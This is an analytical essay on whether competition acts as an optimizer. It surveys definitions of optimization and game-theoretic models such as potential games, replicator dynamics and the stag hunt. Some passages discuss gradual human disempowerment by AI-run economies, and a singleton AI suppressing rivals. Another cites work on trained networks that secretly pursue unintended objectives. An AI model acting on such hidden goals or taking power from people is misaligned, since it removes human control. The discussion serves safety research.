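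### If the economy no longer needs people

Alexander fears that technology will end companies' dependence on people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016) he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change makes it more profitable. Eventually its shareholders are banks run by algorithms, and its batteries power trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. Such an economy might keep growing, and even spread into space, without benefiting anyone.

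Each step is a sensible business decision, but the last ones are harder to believe because somebody owns the banks. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who could no longer compete as workers could live like retirees on the returns from their investments, protected by the same property law that their successors used among themselves. Suppose that capital earns 10% a year and human owners spend 2% of their wealth each year, while automated funds reinvest everything. After 35 years, the humans' wealth will have halved relative to the funds', just as the market in Blume and Easley's model selects against spending. But it will also be about fourteen times as large as at the start, so the owners can live extremely well despite falling behind the funds.

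This helps only people who own something, and only as long as someone enforces their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, is mostly about the second condition. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, and partly because these systems could not run without them. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and people will lose the influence they had from being needed.

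Personal income taxes and social contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in rich countries, so governments have a reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have more reason to please those companies. The companies could use their profits to influence laws, and AI systems could produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. People usually rely on the economy, government and culture to correct one another, for example when voters regulate companies. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and his co-authors fear that all three would drift in the same direction and reinforce each other.

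Soldiers can also be a restraint, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. A government with obedient machines in place of soldiers would not have to worry about such a refusal.

Oil states provide a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves with something other than their citizens' work. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Established institutions can evidently survive even when a government depends much less on taxpayers. But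 Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all.

Another reply is that people would keep control even if they lost their economic value. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers had made AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted, at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems which policies threatened their long-term interests, and have the systems invest and negotiate for them.

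Good advice does not by itself solve a collective action problem. An owner on Alexander's lake gains by disconnecting his filter however well he understands the situation. But AI systems might make it much easier to draft, negotiate and monitor an agreement among thousands of people, and Coase thought the difficulty of doing this was what prevented such agreements. People would have to reach them while companies and governments still needed those people, because afterwards they would have less bargaining power. So Greenblatt's reply shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but avoiding it depends on people acting in time.

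### Whether good values are a handicap

All these arguments assume that caring about the right things puts a competitor at a disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines that assumption in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* The argument is that power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, so anyone who gives up some goodness for power seems to gain an advantage. Carlsmith's examples of goodness include pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He compares consciousness to a holiday that a demanding employer might abolish if unconscious workers could do the job. He warns that the argument is very abstract, and distinguishes several versions of it. The hardest, in his view, is that good values might have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

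The best reason for doubting that competition leads to a race to the bottom is an idea the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls strategy-stealing. Whatever plan agents that care only about gaining resources use, people with better values can use the same plan and then put the resources to different ends. If they start with 99% of the resources, they should end with about 99%. Christiano lists many ways this could fail, but pessimists still need to explain which good thing can't be postponed while people compete for resources.

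Suppose that the locusts grow by 10% each round, while the others spend some of their income on art and care for the weak and so grow by 9%. If the others start with 99% of the total, they still have about 97.5% after 100 rounds. The locusts catch up after about 500 rounds. The size of the handicap therefore matters less than how long the race goes on. If all the resources have owners after 100 rounds, and owners can easily defend what they have, the others lose very little of their share, and even less if they put off most of their spending on art and care until the growth is over.

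Some things can't be put off until the race is over, such as helping people who are suffering now. People who refuse to threaten others can't copy a rival who gains by making threats. And if conscious workers were less efficient, a society that replaced them for the length of the race might have nobody left who wanted to bring them back.

Some good qualities help people compete. Evolution itself produced human affection and fairness, and groups whose members trust each other can make agreements that others can't. That advantage may be smaller where one side is so powerful that it doesn't need the other's trust.

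Carlsmith also assumes that a good future requires people, or other agents, who care about goodness and have a fair amount of power, though he grants that this isn't obvious. If it's true and the handicap is real, these agents might have to stop the locusts from competing at all. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion at the end of his essay, where he hopes for a single AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress every rival. Such an AI would end the race, but if its makers got its values wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

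## Definitions of an optimizing system

Claim (c) is that competition has a direction, towards competitiveness. Many writers go further and say that competition "optimizes". A falling stone also has a direction, but hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. Researchers disagree about what else the word requires, so whether competition qualifies may depend on the definition.

### Flint's definition

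In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves to a small set of states (the target set) from a wide range of starting states (the basin of attraction), despite disturbances.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and measures the error as (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² equals 2. At each step it calculates the slope of the error, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of that slope. At a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses keep rising towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.7 while the program is running, the slope becomes about 6.05, the next guess is 1.694, and the program still ends up at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed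 one of their main variables halfway through.

Any first guess between 0 and 15 works. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but some numbers are outside the basin. A guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, and from a guess of 23, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too large for the computer.

Some systems settle down without meeting the definition. Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one while they roll changes where they stop. The universe tends towards disorder, but almost all its possible states are disordered, so the target set is not small.

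Flint compares optimizing systems on three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly one can tell the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | Reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks it | No separate optimizer | Low: someone would have to reshape the valley |
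| A tree | Recovers from losing leaves and branches | No separate optimizer | Intermediate: someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once |
| A robot that moves a vase | Copes if someone moves the vase, but damage to a few memory cells may disable it | The robot optimizes the position of the vase | High: changing a few memory cells gives it a new destination |

Flint imagines the tree in a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set is every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin includes every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone moves the soil or saws off a branch, the tree will still grow to full size, though with a different shape, and some species can regrow from the stump.

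Flint concludes that the tree optimizes without containing an optimizer. Natural selection only explains where the seed came from, and the tree's DNA does nothing without the cells around it, so neither is the optimizer. Flint compares looking for one to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Anyone who says that competition optimizes needs a case like this, because nobody directs a whole market.

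### Optimization power

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure based on the outcome rather than the process. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks all possible outcomes by a preference ordering and counts those at least as good as the one that happened. The smaller their share of the total, the greater the optimization power. In bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of the total divided by the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Achieving an outcome in the best millionth of outcomes takes about 20 bits.

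Outcomes are seldom equally likely, so the measure also needs a default probability for each outcome, meaning how likely it would be if nothing were optimizing. A reader of the 2023 post pointed out that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The reader also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first.

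Any outcome can look impressive if someone invents a preference ordering to fit it. If a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 tosses, that sequence scores 30 bits for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that describing a system as an optimizer must improve predictions enough to justify the extra assumptions, and that no simpler description should do as well. If a coin always lands heads, one can say so without saying that it "wants" to. Describing a system as an optimizer helps when people can disturb it enough to make its next steps unpredictable but can still predict where it will end up.

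*Order-theoretic optimization* also requires the ordering to be consistent, so that if *a* ranks below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* ranks below *c*. Competition does not always provide such an ordering. Among California's side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past the orange-throated ones. The most common type keeps changing, and none of the three is the most competitive overall.

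### Selection, control and internal search

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two different things. A program that searches for a good design can try one, score it and try another, and only its final choice matters. Demski calls this selection. His term includes natural selection but isn't limited to changes in a population. A heat-seeking missile, by contrast, can't go back and try another path, and each turn affects where it can go next. Demski calls this control. Control is harder to measure, because one has to imagine the paths the missile could have taken.

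Many processes involve both selection and control. A chess program has to play a single game well, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Evolution is hard to classify because it tries out many variants, but each trial is also the life of a real organism. Competition among firms is similar, since the firms that fail have real workers and customers. Demski admits some confusion about the boundary, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process.

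He was responding to a narrower definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on how the system works inside, not on what its behaviour achieves. They worry that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search for an objective its makers didn't intend. For example, a network rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for red things if all the doors in its training mazes are red.

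On this definition, a planning program is an optimizer and a plant is not. Demski objects that plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and that a guided missile might not qualify either if it steers by formula. The definition also fits evolution poorly, because nothing in nature stores a description of genetic fitness and scores organisms against it. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process whose objective is genetic fitness, but they warn that the analogy would not withstand close scrutiny. The definition fits competition among firms poorly for the same reason, although each firm may have its own written objective.

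### Bottle caps and metal bars

Broader definitions can include things that do not seem to be optimizers, which helps to explain why Hubinger and colleagues chose such a narrow one. Suppose that a system counts as optimizing anything that would be much lower without it. A bottle cap would then be an optimizer of the amount of water in the bottle, because the bottle would eventually lose its water without the cap. The AI researcher Daniel Filan, who published this example in 2018, thinks this is plainly wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed. The same definition would also make his liver, his other example, an optimizer of his bank balance, because he would die without it and stop earning money.

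Under Flint's definition, the bottle cap is not an optimizing system, because a drop of water outside the bottle does not go back in, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. The liver is part of an optimizing system, a person trying to earn money, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver itself does the optimizing.

An unevenly heated metal bar meets Flint's definition, as one of his readers noticed. If half of an insulated bar is at 100°C and the other half at 20°C, heat will flow until the whole bar is at 60°C. If someone then warms one end with a match, the temperature will even out again. The states with an even temperature form a tiny part of the basin, which includes every distribution of heat that would leave the bar solid. Cutting off a small piece of the bar would not stop the process, whereas removing a small piece of a computer might disable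 it. Flint accepts a similar case as an optimizing system, a large planet that pulls smaller ones into itself.

Whether a system counts as optimizing, and how strongly, can depend on how one describes the system and its target. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero reaches one state out of 256. With a 64-bit variable, it reaches one out of about 18 quintillion, but it is no better at optimizing. A satellite without an engine does not return to its orbit after a knock, so it is not an optimizing system relative to that orbit. But if it orbits low enough for air to slow it down, it will eventually fall to Earth from a wide range of orbits, so it is an optimizing system relative to the target of reaching Earth.

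Flint's definition may also be too narrow. Another reader objected that some programs seem to optimize even though they never move from worse guesses to better ones. For example, a program can minimize *x*² − 6*x* by setting the slope, 2*x* − 6, to zero and solving for *x*, which gives 3.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, says there is no accepted formal definition of optimization. It allows simple systems like the metal bar to count, but treats agents as the more interesting class. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the open question of how to measure objectively whether a system is optimizing, how much, and for what.

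In a review of Flint's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the definition is not really new. As Flint acknowledges, mathematicians who study dynamical systems already use "attractor" for a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Kosoy added that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that remains inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still move to the target set.

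Kosoy's main objection is that Flint leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, while a ball can only roll to the bottom of the valley it is in. Kosoy argues that if people ignore this difference and talk about the risks of optimization in general, they will have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI. The objection seems right about agents, but it matters less for claim (c), which says only that competition moves in some direction, than for claim (d), which says that competition pursues that direction as an agent would.

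### Recent formal definitions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Suppose there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the direction the mouse took. Guessing at random gives each direction a probability of 50%, which scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes allows a prediction of 80% for the direction of the cheese, which scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese.

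A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose choices can't affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows only that the mouse's behaviour is unlikely to be an accident.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse in a maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just food. If every path led into a black hole, wandering at random would look the same as seeking the black hole. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They suggest simulating many agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour arises among them, without assuming that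 each agent has an internal goal. Such a simulation is closer to competition than a single mouse in a maze is, but someone still has to decide what counts as goal-directed.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency. An observer has to choose where the system ends, which variables to treat as causes, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could be said to have that goal. But an answer that depends on these choices can still be right or wrong once they are fixed, just as people who agree on a frame of reference can measure an object's speed.

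One way to exclude the metal bar is to require a supply of energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who counts only systems far from equilibrium as goal-directed. A tree qualifies, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl does not. But this requirement also rules out the creatures in Lenia, an artificial-life simulation, which meet many of the usual criteria but have no obvious equivalent of energy. The paper suggests classifying systems by the complexity of their attractors instead, but leaves open whether the shape of an attractor's basin is enough to measure goal-directedness.

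*A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goal-directedness to a system's tendency to maintain the conditions for its own survival, rather than to reaching a target set by a designer. A company might meet this condition, but it is unclear what competition would have to do to sustain itself.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimization as having an adjustable strength. As the strength increases, the expected value of the objective rises and probability concentrates on the states with the highest values. Suppose three states have values of 0, 1 and 2. One common rule, the Boltzmann distribution, makes the probability of each state proportional to *e*<sup>*kv*</sup>, where *v* is its value and *k* is the strength. When *k* is 0, all three are equally likely and the average value is 1. When *k* is 1 the average is 1.58, and when *k* is 3 it is 1.95. This suggests checking whether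 fiercer competition reliably produces more of whatever it supposedly optimizes.

### Questions for a test

Although these definitions conflict, the objections to them suggest what anyone who says that a process optimizes should be able to answer:

- What belongs to the system, and what counts as a disturbance from outside?
- What is the target set, specified before anyone knows the outcome?
- How wide is the range of starting states that lead to the target set, and which disturbances can the system recover from?
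- How likely would the outcome be without the supposed optimization?
- Would a simpler description predict the outcome just as well?
- Does any part of the system represent the target, search for ways to reach it or learn from failure?
- How large a change would it take to give the system a different target?

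## Testing competition against the definitions

Game theorists have simple models of competition in which each of these questions has an answer. In some models, the players' separate moves lead to the same outcome from almost any starting point. In others, the outcome depends on where the players start, or the players never settle.

### A function that nobody holds

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in which a single function, the potential, represents every player's incentives. When one player changes their move and the others don't, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In his economics lecture *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) says that people in such games respond to incentives as though they shared one payoff function, even if their interests conflict considerably. The prisoner's dilemma is one of his examples.

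With the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), we can set the potential of mutual cooperation at zero. The first player to defect goes from 3 points to 5, so the potential rises to 2. The other player then defects too and goes from 0 to 1, which raises the potential to 3.

| Outcome | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

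If the players take turns revising their moves, and each picks the move with the higher payoff at that moment, they end up at mutual defection whichever of the four outcomes they start from. If somebody then switches one player's move to cooperation, that player soon defects again.

The total falls because the potential leaves out what each player does to the other. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, explains that each player's payoff in a potential game is the potential plus a second term that depends only on what the others do. Here the second term is 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 if the other player defects. A player who switches to defecting against a cooperator raises the potential by 2 but cuts the other player's second term by 5, so the other player's payoff falls by 3. Players can't change their own second term, so it doesn't affect their choices.

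The fish farms work the same way. Each owner who disconnects a filter gains $299 and lowers the farms' total profit by $700. As the number of polluting farms goes from zero to a thousand, the potential rises from zero to $299,000, while total profit falls from $700,000 to zero. If an inspector reconnected 500 filters and never came back, the owners would disconnect them again. None of the owners is trying to raise the potential, and they would all be better off if it were zero.

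But climbing a potential isn't always harmful. According to Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), the potential in traffic is typically unrelated to the total payoff. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and a second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone ends up on it and drives for an hour. If they split evenly between the roads, the average trip would be 45 minutes.

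Now suppose the first road takes 90 minutes multiplied by its share of the drivers, and the second takes 30 minutes multiplied by its share. A quarter of the drivers will settle on the first road, and every trip will take 22.5 minutes, the lowest possible average. Sandholm notes that the potential is proportional to the total payoff when delays on all the roads grow with the same power of traffic, as they do here. The drivers are equally selfish in both examples, but only in the first do their choices make the average trip longer than necessary.

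### Defection in a large population

The replicator equation gives a version of the dilemma in which nobody has to reason about incentives. Suppose people in a large population meet in random pairs, and each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Sandholm points out that the equation describes both natural selection and people copying others who are doing better.

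If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 3*x* on average and a defector gets 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. A defector therefore always gets more, by 1 + *x*. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², and the average potential of a random pair is 3 − 2*x* − *x*².

| Share of cooperators | Average potential of a pair | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 2.69 |
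| 50% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| 0% | 3 | 1 |

Cooperators dwindle towards zero in any mixed population. *Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control* (2020) shows this for a dilemma with different payoffs. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) proves that whenever the four payoffs are in the usual order, universal defection is stable even though universal cooperation would give a higher payoff. The average payoff does not always fall steadily as defection spreads. If defecting against a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, the average would first rise slightly, to 3.08 when a sixth of the population defected, before falling to 1.

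How much the population stands to lose does not affect the process. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that adding a constant to what every type earns against a particular kind of opponent does not change the equation's result. If everybody got an extra 100 points from meeting a cooperator, universal cooperation would earn each member 103 points and universal defection still only 1, but cooperation would disappear exactly as fast as before.

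Exactly how people change their behaviour also matters less than one might expect. Sandholm shows that the potential never falls under any rule that makes strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread faster. So if an industry's incentives have a potential, we can predict that it will rise without knowing whether careless firms are taking customers from careful ones or careful firms are copying careless ones.

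If competition optimizes something, more intense competition should produce more of it, and here it does. Under the logit rule, people usually choose the option that pays more, but a noise level determines how often they choose the other. Less noise represents more intense competition. When noise is so high that people choose at random, half of them cooperate and the average payoff is 2.25. At a noise level of 1, about 23% cooperate and the average is 1.63. At 0.25, fewer than 2% cooperate and the average is 1.05.

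Who meets whom does affect the outcome. Sandholm describes a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which people on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours and then copy whichever neighbour did best. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets a larger prize while the cooperator loses slightly. With a prize of 1.7, a few islands of cooperators survive among the defectors. With a prize of 1.55, most people cooperate, apart from a web of defectors. At 1.65, clusters of both types keep forming and breaking up, and the share of cooperators settles at about 30%.

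All three are prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperation survives because cooperators tend to live next to other cooperators. Sandholm adds that these copying rules are relatively favourable to cooperation, although cooperation can also last a long time under other rules. The payoff table alone therefore doesn't determine where the process ends up.

### Contests that nobody wins outright

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, apart from ties, a contest between two types can end in only three ways under the replicator equation. One type may take over from any mixed start, the two may settle into a stable mixture, or either may take over depending on their initial shares. Alexander's rats are an example of the first outcome.

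The biologist John Maynard Smith used an example of the second to explain why animals so often threaten each other without fighting. Suppose two animals want the same food, worth 2 points. If both only threaten, they share it. If one attacks and the other only threatens, the attacker gets all of it. If both attack, each is equally likely to win the food or to be injured and lose 10 points. Attackers do well while they are rare, but the more of them there are, the more often they injure each other. The population settles with a fifth of the animals attacking.

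Competition has a definite target here, but four-fifths of the animals are still peaceful when the population reaches it. Similarly, a careful majority of firms could last indefinitely if skipping safety tests was profitable only while most firms were careful, perhaps because a second accident would frighten customers away from any firm that had skipped the tests.

With three types, there may be no target. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If rock is common, paper spreads, followed by scissors and then rock again. Under the replicator equation, the three shares circle endlessly around the point where each is a third. The average payoff is zero throughout, so the population never gets better or worse at the game.

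*Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) explains that a game with a potential can't contain a loop of improving moves. The potential would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. Rock-paper-scissors contains such a loop. If both players start with rock, one gains by switching to paper, the other then gains by switching to scissors, and the first gains again by switching back to rock. If they keep taking turns this way, they eventually return to an earlier pair of choices, so the game has no potential.

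Flint allows a target set to be a loop of states, so cycling alone doesn't disqualify a process. In *The ground of optimization*, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of such a loop, but he also says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a knock it stays in its new orbit. The second statement fits his definition better, and it applies to this version of rock-paper-scissors. If a few hundred players of rock left the game, the shares would follow a different loop and never return to the old one.

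Small changes to the game produce different results. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, if a win adds more than a loss takes away, the shares spiral in to a third each. If a loss takes away more, they spiral outwards until almost everyone is playing rock, then almost everyone paper, and so on. With these same payoffs, people who choose the best reply to the current shares, instead of copying each other, approach a fixed triangular loop. They would return to it after a disturbance, so the loop is a target set in Flint's sense. But it is hard to say what they would be optimizing, since no state on the loop is better than the one a third of the way round from it.

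With four types, the process can be chaotic. In one of Sandholm's examples, the shares keep circling, but one type reaches more than 60% of the population in some cycles and stays below 40% in others. Rough information about the past doesn't help much in predicting which will happen next.

Competition also doesn't always remove inferior types. Sandholm adds a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, a "feeble twin" that scores a tenth of a point less than scissors against every opponent. The twin never disappears if people try options at random and keep those that beat what they were doing, a loss takes away more points than a win adds, and the share of people using each option keeps cycling. Whenever scissors is doing well, the twin is doing nearly as well and attracts people from rock or paper. The twin would disappear if people only copied each other, so whether competition removes a plainly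 worse option can depend on how people find out about their options.

### When history decides

The stag hunt is an example of the third possible ending. With the payoffs used earlier (4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare), everyone ends up hunting stag if more than 75% of the population starts out doing so, and everyone ends up hunting hare if fewer than 75% do. Two otherwise identical villages could end up hunting different animals because one started at 76% and the other at 74%.

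This game has a potential with two peaks. If the potential is set to zero when everyone hunts hare, it falls to −1.125 when 75% hunt stag and rises to −1 when everyone does. Each hunter gets 3 at the higher peak, where everyone hunts hare, and 4 at the lower peak, where everyone hunts stag. Competition moves the population toward the higher peak if fewer than 75% hunt stag at the start, and toward the lower one if more than 75% do.

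Occasional mistakes can move a population from one peak to the other. In a village of twenty stag hunters, about five would have to hunt hare by mistake in the same round to end the stag hunting, while about fifteen hare hunters would have to make the opposite mistake to restore it. Sandholm explains that over a long enough period such a village would spend nearly all its time hunting hare. But if each hunter makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, five mistakes in the same round will happen only about once in 700,000 rounds. In a village of two thousand, a shift that needs the same proportion of mistakes would effectively never happen. Sandholm therefore thinks that a large population's history is usually a better guide to its behavior than a prediction for the very long run.

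This changes if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters live in a circle and each hunts with the person on either side. If one of them switches to hare by mistake, each neighbour now has one partner who hunts stag and one who hunts hare, and can expect 3 from hunting hare but only 2 from hunting stag. The neighbours switch, then their neighbours do, until everyone in the circle hunts hare.

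### What "more competitive" means

Alexander writes that once an agent has become "more competitive by sacrificing a common value", its rivals must make the same sacrifice or lose their place. If "more competitive" just means "more likely to win", his claim is only that the rivals will lose if they are more likely to lose.

The prisoner's dilemma allows a definition that isn't circular. Defecting pays more at every mix of cooperators and defectors, so one can call it the competitive choice in advance and then check whether it spreads. The same is true of disconnecting a filter on the lake. In the other games, the choice that pays more depends on what everyone else does. Attacking pays more than threatening only while fewer than a fifth of the animals attack, and hunting hare pays more than hunting stag only while fewer than 75% hunt stag. How well rock does depends on how many others play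 scissors and how many play paper. Hare hunters won in one of the two villages and stag hunters in the other, so anyone who said that competition maximized competitiveness in both would be calling the winners more competitive only because they had won.

If competitiveness means doing better than the average rival, a group can't become more competitive as a whole, because its members' average advantage over the group's average is always zero.

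The potential is a better candidate because one can calculate it from the payoffs before anybody moves. In another set of lecture slides, *Potential Games*, defecting always gains one point, so the potential is the number of defectors. In the lake example it is $299 for each polluting farm, and in the road example it depends on how delays grow with traffic. These quantities share only the way they are derived. Many contests have no potential, and where one exists, raising it may help the competitors, hurt them or do neither.

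So claim (c), that competition has a direction, is true of some contests and false of others. To apply it to a particular industry, one has to say which practice is more profitable and whether that depends on how many rivals adopt it. "Skipping tests is profitable however many others skip them" is a testable claim of this kind. "Competition favours the competitive" is true by definition, so it doesn't support any prediction.

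### Which contests are optimizing systems

Under Flint's definition, only some of these contests count as optimization. The table assumes that players respond to current payoffs, that pairs in a population form at random, and that a type nobody uses stays unused.

| Contest | States | Target set | Basin of attraction | Disturbances it recovers from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with two players | Four outcomes | Both defect | All four | A change to either player's move |
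| Fish farms | Every arrangement of filters | No filters | Every arrangement | Reconnecting any number of filters |
| Prisoner's dilemma in a population | Shares of cooperators and defectors | No cooperators | Any share of defectors above zero | An influx of cooperators |
| Threatening and attacking | Shares of the two types | A fifth attack | Any mixture | Any change that leaves some of both types |
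| Rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses | Shares of the three types | None | None | None |
| Stag hunt | Share who hunt stag | Everyone hunts stag, or everyone hunts hare | Above 75%, or below 75% | Changes that don't cross 75% |

All of the examples except rock-paper-scissors qualify as optimizing systems. The stag hunt counts either as two optimizing systems or as one with two target states, like a ball that can roll into either of two hollows. None of them has a part that does the optimizing, so they resemble the ball or the tree more than the robot with the vase.

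They also recover from only one kind of disturbance, a change in who is doing what. Flint imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone put a barrier in the way, gravity would leave the ball stuck behind it, but the robot could lift the ball over. A charge on pollution is like that barrier, and the model of the lake includes no way around it. Real owners might pump out their waste at night or bribe the inspector. But then the owners would be doing the planning, and how hard they were to stop would depend on how clever they were and how much money they could save.

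### Whether a tax is a new target

The lake may be retargetable, because a government can change its target by charging owners who don't use a filter. At $298 a month every farm still ends up polluting, and at $300 every farm ends up with a filter, although owners respond to their profits in the same way in both cases.

Flint's test in *The ground of optimization* is whether a "microscopic perturbation" can give a system a new target while it goes on optimizing. The robot with the vase passes easily, and the tree passes less easily because its DNA is in every cell. The incentive to pollute the lake is also spread across a thousand businesses, but a single law can change it in all of them at once, so in this respect the lake is easier to retarget than a tree. If the lake already has inspectors who collect a charge of $298, changing one number in the rules is enough.

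If there are no inspectors, someone has to hire them, pay them and keep them honest, which is more like digging a new valley for the ball. A charge also offers a narrower choice of targets than the robot does. One can have the robot put the vase anywhere it can reach, but a charge can only lead to outcomes that inspectors can observe and that some set of payments makes stable. The charge must also stay in place, because the owners would go back to polluting if the government abolished it.

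In the stag hunt, by contrast, a temporary payment to stag hunters could raise their share above 75%, and stag hunting would continue after the payments stopped. The same amount of public money may therefore achieve much more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that whoever spends it has correctly identified which game people are playing.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system contains only the farms, the law is an outside change that retargets it. If it includes the legislature, the owners' campaign against the charge is also part of the system, and the lake may return to its old target after a few years. Either way, the ability to change the target does not show that the lake has a goal. A small movement of a railway switch also sends trains to a new destination, but the track has no goal.

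### The other definitions

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power depends on the preference ordering chosen. Suppose the lake's 2<sup>1000</sup> arrangements of filters are all equally likely by default. Universal pollution scores 1,000 bits if the arrangements are ranked by their potential, because it is the single best one, but zero if they are ranked by total profit, because every arrangement is at least as good. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description predict as well. Competition on the lake fails this condition, because "each owner saves $299 by disconnecting" predicts everything that happens there.

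Demski's distinction between selection and control doesn't fit well either. A selection process tries out options and keeps the best, but nobody does this with arrangements of the lake, and the farms lose real money along the way. A controller responds to the state of what it controls, but a farm owner gains the same $299 from polluting whether ten farms are polluting or nine hundred. Drivers are closer to controllers because they respond to congestion, but each controls only their own journey.

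None of these contests meets the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* merely by being competitive, because none of them involves an internal search for plans that serve an objective. The rats don't plan at all. A company's planning department may search for plans that serve the company, and a cartel might do the same for a whole industry, but the cartel would be replacing competition with a plan.

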